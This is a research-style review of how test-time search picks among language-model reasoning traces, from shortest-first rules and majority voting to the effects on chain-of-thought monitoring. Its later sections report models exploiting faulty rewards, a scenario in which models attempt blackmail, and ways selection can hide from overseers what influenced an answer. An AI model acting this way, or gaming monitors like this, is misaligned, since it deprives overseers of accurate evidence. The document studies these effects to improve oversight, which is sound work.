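A program can select the shortest trace without waiting for the others to finish. Short-m@k, a rule from Hassid and colleagues, starts k traces in parallel and stops them all as soon as m have finished reasoning. It then takes a majority vote among those m and breaks ties in favor of the shortest trace.

Suppose five traces would take 4,000, 6,000, 9,000, 12,000 and 19,000 tokens if they all ran to the end.

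| Rule | Votes | Tokens generated | Length of the wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 | 50,000 | 19,000 |
| Stop after three finish | 3 | 37,000 | 9,000 |
| Stop after one finishes | 1 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Adding traces slows majority voting, because one of them is more likely to be very long, but speeds up short-m@k, because more of them are likely to be short.

With Nemotron, taking the first trace to finish reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed. For the other three models, this method beat majority voting only up to total budgets of 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question. Voting among the first three traces to finish beat ordinary majority voting at every budget, by about 2 points for QwQ at 80,000 tokens and about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000.

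QwQ's accuracy fell slightly when the program chose the single shortest trace from a larger pool. A larger pool moves the choice towards the extreme of the score, as Dorner and colleagues showed for verifiers, so the rule depends more on the reliability of the very shortest traces, which often are not the best ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten responses per question by length for two small models on two mathematics benchmarks. The shortest response was the most accurate in only one of the four model-benchmark combinations, and the second-shortest or fourth-shortest was the most accurate in the others. Voting among three traces gives some protection against a bad shortest one.

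*The Virtues of Brevity* (Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing the shortest trace with majority voting on 400 AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench programming problems, using five samples per problem.

| Generator | Benchmark | Average sample | Shortest | Majority vote | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 85.0% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 78.2% |
| Grok-3-mini | AIME | 81.0% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 74.9% |
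| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 89.5% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench | 76.5% | 79.2% | – | 76.5% |
| Grok-3-mini | LiveCodeBench | 69.5% | 69.2% | – | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | LiveCodeBench | 78.6% | 79.5% | – | 76.8% |

On AIME, majority voting was ahead by a point or less, but the shortest-first rule used fewer tokens. Unlike voting, the rule can also choose between two samples that disagree, and it works on outputs such as programs, which rarely match word for word. But it helped much less on the programming problems, where only DeepSeek-R1 gained more than a point.

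Choosing the shortest trace can also be combined with majority voting. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a vote that favors answers that appear often and have short solutions. They found that it clearly outperformed ordinary majority voting.

### Why longer traces are more often wrong

Length could predict errors because the generator writes more when it is stuck. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On the mathematics problems, Nemotron's correct traces averaged 106 of these words and its incorrect traces averaged 269. Even among traces of similar length, the incorrect ones nearly always contained more. A generator may also start with a wrong guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models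 form a preliminary answer as soon as they read a question, and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it.

Training may strengthen the pattern. Dinardi and colleagues point to common training algorithms that divide a response's reward by its length. A penalty of 1 is 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens but 0.0001 over 10,000. A model that can detect when it is probably wrong could therefore learn to keep writing. Their evidence for this is indirect. When two solutions to the same problem were both correct, the longer one had a higher density of words expressing uncertainty in 58% to 67% of cases. But their word list includes "if", "suppose" and "could", which are ordinary words in mathematics.

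A third possibility is that the extra reasoning itself causes errors. Zeng and colleagues tested this by removing the final answer from solutions to AIME problems, adding "Wait" or "Alternatively", and having the model continue, for 40 rounds. QwQ and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 became steadily less accurate. Three other models improved at first and then fluctuated, with most of the gains coming from solutions that were originally short. Extra reasoning can therefore make some models less accurate, but it can also help when a trace ended early.

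In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether length still matters when the approach to the problem stays the same. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired short traces with traces from the same model that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked.

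In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. With the plan fixed, longer traces from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than shorter ones on MATH-500. That difference is close to zero, although it can't be compared directly with the correlation. The result held when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead.

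Longer traces were more accurate in some cases, by 1.9 points for DeepSeek's distilled R1 models on MATH-500 and by 7.9 points for Mistral 7B, which is not a reasoning model, on GSM8K. Wang and Reid examined the extra tokens and found that restating and elaborating never distinguished pairs in which the longer trace did better from pairs in which it did worse. Checking and testing results did distinguish them for the distilled models.

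So wordiness probably doesn't explain why long traces are worse. The fixed-plan comparison is weaker evidence about abandoned attempts, because requiring the same plan probably excludes many of the traces in which the generator switched approaches. Those traces may be why length is informative in ordinary samples.

The strength of the link between length and accuracy also differs between models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted responses to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% in the third and fourth groups to 44% in the longest, where Qwen3-30B-Thinking's was still 84%. These figures mix easy and hard problems, so they can't predict how well the shortest-first rule would work, but they are a reason to test it on each model separately.

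### Choosing a short trace and cutting a long one

If short traces for a question are correct more often, choosing a short one from several finished traces raises accuracy, whatever the reason for the correlation. But cutting a trace short helps only if that trace would have done no better by continuing.

Suppose a generator finds a direct approach to a problem in 60% of its traces. These traces take 4,000 tokens each and are correct 90% of the time. The other 40% get stuck, take 12,000 tokens each and are correct 40% of the time. If the program forced the stuck traces to answer after 4,000 tokens, they would be correct only 10% of the time.

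| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One complete trace | 70% |
| Shortest of five complete traces | 89% |
| One trace, cut at 4,000 tokens | 58% |

The correlation between length and accuracy is the same in all three rows. Short-m@k is safe in this respect because it discards unfinished traces instead of forcing the model to answer from them.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, correct solutions were on average shorter than incorrect ones to the same question, for every model and benchmark. But limiting responses to fewer than 16,000 tokens considerably lowered accuracy on AIME. A response that hits such a limit usually gives no answer, so this test is harsher than asking the model to answer early.

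A single limit on trace length also ignores differences in difficulty between questions. In Hassid and colleagues' data, the correct traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 14,400 on the hardest third. A cap of 10,000 tokens would leave most solutions to easy problems intact but cut off many correct solutions to hard ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that discarding finished traces longer than about 12,000 words improved results on AIME problems from two years, but that much lower cutoffs quickly became harmful. Comparing traces only with others for the same question avoids applying one limit to both easy and hard problems.

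*DTS* (2025) searches for short traces while the model is still generating them. It treats all possible traces as a tree of tokens and argues that the best solution lies on the shortest path from the root to an end point. Taken literally, the shortest path is to stop immediately and produce an empty output, as exact search did for half of the translations. DTS explores only a small part of the tree, so, like beam search with a narrow beam, it is unlikely to find the empty output that its criterion ranks first.

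### How much of a correct trace is redundant

Zhai and colleagues did cut traces short, to measure how much of a correct one the generator needed. They took 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and divided them into steps. They then made the generator answer after the first step, after the second, and so on. If a trace has N steps and the generator first answers correctly after step k:

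redundancy = 1 − k ÷ N

A ten-step trace that already gives the right answer after step 2 is 80% redundant. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and benchmark. It was lower on the hardest MATH-500 problems, at 46% to 85%. When GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning phase, answered from the same partial traces, redundancy was 31% to 60%.

These figures are upper estimates of what a program could save. The researchers found where to cut each trace by comparing its early answers with the correct one, which a program in use can't do. A lucky guess also counts, even if the generator would change its answer one step later. The first step alone was enough for more than half of the correct traces from QwQ and Qwen3, so those models probably needed little written reasoning for many of these problems. The measurement also leaves out incorrect traces, some of which might have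 become correct with more reasoning.

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) instead looks for the step where the correct answer first appears in the trace. By this measure too, more than half of the samples from each model it tested contained a significant number of ineffective steps.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training that rewards only the final answer. In their mathematical model, solving a problem takes K successful moves. At each step the generator can stop, write something that makes no progress, or attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if K moves have succeeded by the time it stops and 0 otherwise. They prove that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

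As stated, the theorem is false. A generator that can track how many moves have succeeded can stop after the Kth success. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, it needs six attempts on average and always earns the full reward. The argument works for a generator that can't detect whether it has finished. Its chance of having made at least three successful moves is 66% after six attempts, 98% after 12 and 99.98% after 20, so one more attempt always helps slightly. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, stopping after 12 attempts would be best.

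If a generator can detect that it has finished, a reward based only on outcomes neither encourages nor discourages further steps. The reward stays at 1 even if the generator adds a hundred empty steps after the Kth success. This claim is weaker than the theorem, but it is enough to explain why training would leave existing redundancy in place. Dividing rewards by length, as Dinardi and colleagues describe, would encourage the generator to lengthen wrong answers.

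Developers can shorten a model's reasoning by penalizing length or by choosing shorter training examples. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ write ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions, then trained three versions of Qwen2.5-32B, using the shortest solution to each question, the longest or a random one. On the competition problems, the version trained on the shortest solutions scored 57.9%, compared with 56.3% for random solutions and 56.0% for the longest. It also used 5.8% fewer tokens than the version trained on random solutions. The differences in accuracy are small for a test of 90 problems.

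### Problems that need one long trace

Some problems take many steps that depend on one another, and no number of short attempts can replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, constructed examples from graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The generator reads a shuffled list of edges and must decide which of two targets is connected to a starting point, given that exactly one is.

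In the simplest version, the graph consists of two separate paths of L edges each. The starting point is at one end of one path, and there is a target at the far end of each path. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a trace gets information about the graph only through lookups, each of which returns the neighbors of one point. With L − 1 lookups, a trace can follow the path to its end. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, its answer is correct exactly half the time, and a vote among any number of such traces is no more accurate.

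The second construction, the bridge graph, is hard even for traces long enough to reach the target with lucky guesses. It is a chain of d sections, each with one path of length l and another of length 2l, and nothing at an intersection indicates which is shorter. The shortest route has length l × d, but a trace that has to guess at each intersection will usually need more lookups. If its budget is a fixed percentage below 1.5 × l × d lookups, its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially as d grows. A single trace with slightly more than 2 × l × d lookups almost always succeeds when d is large.

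Suppose there are 20 sections and the budget covers only the shortest route. Even if a trace has a 50% chance of choosing the short path in each section, only about one trace in a million reaches the target, and the rest guess. A majority vote would need about 200 billion such traces to be correct two thirds of the time. If a program could check each route, about a million traces would give a 63% chance of finding the target.

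The assumption about lookups is plausible for language models but unproven, though experiments support the general pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on bridge graphs and counted how often the models wrote a valid route. At the greatest depth, models trained on full searches, including the wrong turns, always wrote a valid route, while those trained only on shortest routes never did. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting helped only beyond that point. Once the traces were long enough, adding more traces became the better use of computation.

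These results do not directly contradict the shortest-first rule, because the rule sets no limit on length. If a generator always continues until it reaches a target, the shortest trace is the one with the fewest wrong turns, and its answer is correct. The rule fails if some traces stop before reaching the target.

Suppose that on a hard question with two possible answers, 20% of traces end early with a guess, and the other 80% contain the full reasoning and are correct 95% of the time. A single trace is then correct 86% of the time. Among ten traces, there is an 89% chance that at least one ends early. Choosing the shortest trace then selects a guess, so overall accuracy falls to 55%, while majority voting would be correct about 99% of the time. As with the wide beams that returned empty translations, considering more candidates makes it more likely that the rule will select a bad output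 because it is short.

Some evidence suggests that models do stop reasoning too early. Su and colleagues found that their small models sometimes wrote less than necessary on questions beyond their ability. On the hardest third of GPQA questions, correct traces were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer for all four models that Hassid and colleagues tested, so length did not help identify the correct ones. On the hardest mathematics problems, though, correct traces were still shorter.

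### Position bias and other biases

A trace can also be wrong because something irrelevant influenced its answer. Position bias, for example, is favoring an option or a document because of its place in a list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that document position affected reasoning models less than other models when they answered questions using several documents. It concludes that more reasoning effectively reduces the bias. But the two groups of models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

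*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on the same questions, which were designed to reveal cognitive biases, and varied how much each model reasoned. The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated quantities where one side of a threshold was more agreeable to their values than the other. In most models, longer traces were less biased, and for Claude Opus 4.7 this held on eight of the nine questions. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the disagreeable side. Many of the short traces are therefore ones where the model stopped after an agreeable first estimate, so the correlation between length and bias is not evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias.

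A program that chose the shortest trace would then tend to return the agreeable estimates. Stopping early in mathematics often means that the solution went smoothly, but on these questions it may only mean that nothing prompted the model to recheck an answer it was already inclined to give.

Cutting reasoning traces at several points would help to test whether longer reasoning increases position bias. An experimenter could force an answer at each cut, then repeat the test with the options in a different order. If answers from later cuts of the same traces depended more on the order, the added reasoning would be increasing the bias. Comparing short traces with long ones can't establish this, because the traces may have differed from the start.

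## What shortened or selected reasoning tells an overseer

Overseers read a language model's reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of a second model, called a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. First, a model has to write down intermediate results on hard problems, because a Transformer can carry out only so many dependent steps before it must store something in the text. Second, models often reason in the text even on easier problems that they could answer without it. For example, models that exploit a faulty reward or manipulate data have often written plainly that they meant to.

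Korbak and colleagues worried that training could make traces less informative. If developers reward short traces or a certain style, the model learns to produce them, and its traces may reflect its decisions less closely. A length penalty, for example, might teach it to skip important steps. The researchers presented this as a risk to study, since nobody yet knew how much of this training pressure would make traces less informative.

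### Training models to reason briefly

In October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the worry about length on three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each one on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems in three ways:

- ThinkPrune cuts every training response off at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and rewards correct answers, so responses that are already short feel no pressure.
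- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and gives the shorter correct ones a higher reward.

A trace is usually called faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, which nobody can observe directly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead measure how much a trace helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In one task, the model decides from a short description whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without the trace for the first patient.

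faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Before training, Olmo's trace raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. This gain of 13.7 points, out of a possible 35.8, gives a faithfulness of 38.4%.

| Faithfulness | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
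| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but some methods cut traces by 40% to 65% without reducing it. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% and left faithfulness unchanged, and the group length penalty shortened them by 65% and raised faithfulness.

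In eight of the 11 settings, more than half of the loss came from the model answering less consistently. If a model gives its usual answer to a question only 60% of the time, no reader can predict its answer correctly more often than that. Before training, Olmo said yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it said yes in about half of its samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably.

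Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. These figures are rough because the 15 settings come from only nine trained models, since the three L1 targets share one model.

To measure monitorability, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the monitor catches more influenced answers and raises fewer false alarms.

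Models trained to reason more briefly mostly remained monitorable. When the cue was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. With the medical cues, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1's 512-token target lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B's falling from 0.87 to 0.62. That setting also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 89% to 69%, so a developer would have had another reason to reject it.

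Such short traces may still have revealed the user's opinion because acknowledging it takes only one sentence. The losses on the medical cues depended on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's, rather than on their absolute length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

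### Rewarding only the answer

A reward for correct answers puts no direct pressure on the trace, but it doesn't make the trace informative either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with such a reward on 40 reasoning tasks and measured two properties of its traces (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, April 2026).

- Causal importance: cut the trace at each token, force an answer, and compare the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace. If the average difference is near zero, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.
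- Sufficiency: delete the answer from the trace, then have another model work out the answer from the trace alone and again with the question in view. The trace is sufficient if the two answers agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. In a task about rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model the researchers trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, scoring 5 points higher on average. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction, because when a model doesn't need the text to solve a task, there is little to make its answer depend on what it writes.

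Two changes to training reduced this problem. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without lowering accuracy.

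### What carries over to search

Both studies are about training, which changes the generator. Search instead takes many traces from an unchanged generator and uses a score to choose the one shown to the overseer, so only some of these findings can apply to search.

Search can't make the generator less consistent, but voting can make the answers the system returns more consistent. If a generator gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority vote among five samples gives that answer 68% of the time, which makes the system easier to predict. A scorer that often favored the rarer answer would have the opposite effect.

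Selecting short traces might reduce monitorability, as heavy shortening does, if a generator's short traces are short because they leave out what influenced the answer. Ordinary best-of-n shortens traces far less than L1's lowest target did. If score and length have a correlation of −0.3, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates shortens the average trace by about half a standard deviation. Choosing the shortest candidate reduces length more, and roughly halved it for one of the models that Hassid and colleagues tested.

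Padding a trace would lower its measured causal importance. If the probability of the right answer jumps from near zero to near one a fifth of the way through a trace, the score is about a fifth of its maximum, however essential that first fifth was. A search that favors padded traces could therefore make reasoning look less important to the answer, even though the generator reasons as before.

When a system selects among several answers, the one it returns depends on the score as well as the reasoning. The trace can't show the score's effect because the generator wrote it before the scorer evaluated it. The scorer also can't be relied on to pick the trace that more accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only the text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a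 justification written after the fact.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have run a complete search and tested whether the reasoning traces it returned were easier or harder to monitor than unselected ones. The closest evidence comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* by Chua and Evans (2025), who wanted to explain the effects of training. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer D. When this cue changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model's response described the cue's influence 59% of the time.

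Chua and Evans then sampled ten more responses to each question. From these they took two with the same answer, one that acknowledged the cue and one that didn't, and had GPT-4o rate how well each followed instructions. Leaving out ties, the response that didn't acknowledge the cue scored higher 63% of the time for Gemini's reasoning model and 71% for Qwen's. A rule that picked the shorter response chose the one that didn't acknowledge the cue 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen.

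This is good evidence that a scorer can favor traces that are harder to monitor, because the question and the answer stayed the same. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice, because the test compared pairs rather than full pools and GPT-4o rated obedience to instructions, not the correctness of reasoning. A verifier trained on mathematics might have the opposite preference, or none.

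*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) addresses a related question but doesn't settle this one. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told not to reason. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose from 0.27 with one sample to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with 20. But these scores are averages over all the samples, with none selected, so the expected score should be the same however many samples are drawn from the same model and prompt. The jump therefore looks like a measurement fault.

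Selecting individual steps can change what a model does as well as what an overseer reads. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional scenario that often led them to attempt blackmail. At chosen points in a trace, the researchers sampled several next sentences from the model and kept one with a particular meaning, such as doubt. This is a single round of step-level search with meaning as the score, and it eliminated blackmail in some cases. Sentences about self-preservation, however, had almost no effect on the decision. A search that selected against them would change what the overseer reads much more than what the model does.

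### One trace out of sixteen

Suppose a prompt contains a hint that influences every answer. All of the generator's traces reach the same answer, but only 80% mention the hint. An overseer reads only the trace that best-of-n returns. The table shows how often that trace mentions the hint under three invented scorers. Given one trace that mentions the hint and one that omits it, the middle scorer ranks the omitting trace higher 70% of the time, which is close to the highest figure for GPT-4o. Its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of trace.

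| Candidates | Scorer indifferent to the hint | Prefers omission in 70% of pairs | Always prefers omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 41% |
| 16 | 80% | 54% | 3% |
| 64 | 80% | 43% | almost never |

With 16 candidates and the middle scorer, the overseer would conclude that the model acknowledges the hint about half the time, even though the generator has not changed and produced every trace. A scorer that always preferred traces mentioning the hint would mislead the overseer in the other direction, raising the share of selected traces that mention it from 80% to 99.8% with only four candidates.

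An identity from Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gives the size of the error. Let A be 1 if a trace acknowledges the hint and C be 1 if the search returns it. Then:

share among returned traces − share among all traces = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

With four candidates, P(C = 1) is 0.25. The middle scorer's covariance is about −0.03, which gives the 13-point drop. Pan and Pan derived the identity for a filter that selects among questions rather than among candidates for one question, but the algebra is the same. Their filter keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly. For GLM-5.3, it raised measured faithfulness from 50.7% to 58.1% on 1,000 arithmetic tasks. An overseer can't calculate the covariance from the returned traces alone.

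### What an overseer would need to record

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence to report whether those traces represent the model's decision process. For a searched trace, that would take at least four records:

- The number of candidates. For a search over steps, this means the number in each round and the number kept.
- The scorer, including its version, the rule that combines step scores, and any term for length.
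- The discarded traces and their scores, since the winner's score alone tends to be inflated.
- The length of the returned trace compared with unselected traces for the same problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that this ratio is more informative than a token count.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that voting and reward-based selection both lose the useful partial work in discarded traces. An overseer also loses the baseline of how the generator ordinarily reasons. If storing every trace is too expensive, a program running best-of-n could save one candidate at random from each pool, with the winner included in the draw. Each saved trace would then be an ordinary sample from the generator. If 80% of the generator's traces had some feature, a sample from 400 pools would estimate that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

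This shortcut doesn't work for beam search, because earlier rounds of selection have already shaped the surviving candidates. The overseer would need separate, unselected samples from the generator.

The baseline also helps with signs that are visible only across many traces. Macar and colleagues found that one model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when a prompt contained a hint. Choosing short traces could produce a similar drop without a hint, since longer traces tend to contain more changes of direction. Only a comparison with unselected traces could separate the two causes.

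Discarded traces matter most when the monitor selects which traces are returned. Korbak and colleagues mention that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if resampling takes little compute. Suppose 5% of a generator's traces show misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. If the program resamples until a trace passes, only about 0.6% of the returned traces involve misbehaviour, so the output is safer. But an overseer who reads only those traces would greatly underestimate how often the generator misbehaves. An overseer who also reads the log of rejected attempts would see that the monitor flagged about 9% of all traces, and that nearly half of the flagged traces did involve misbehaviour.
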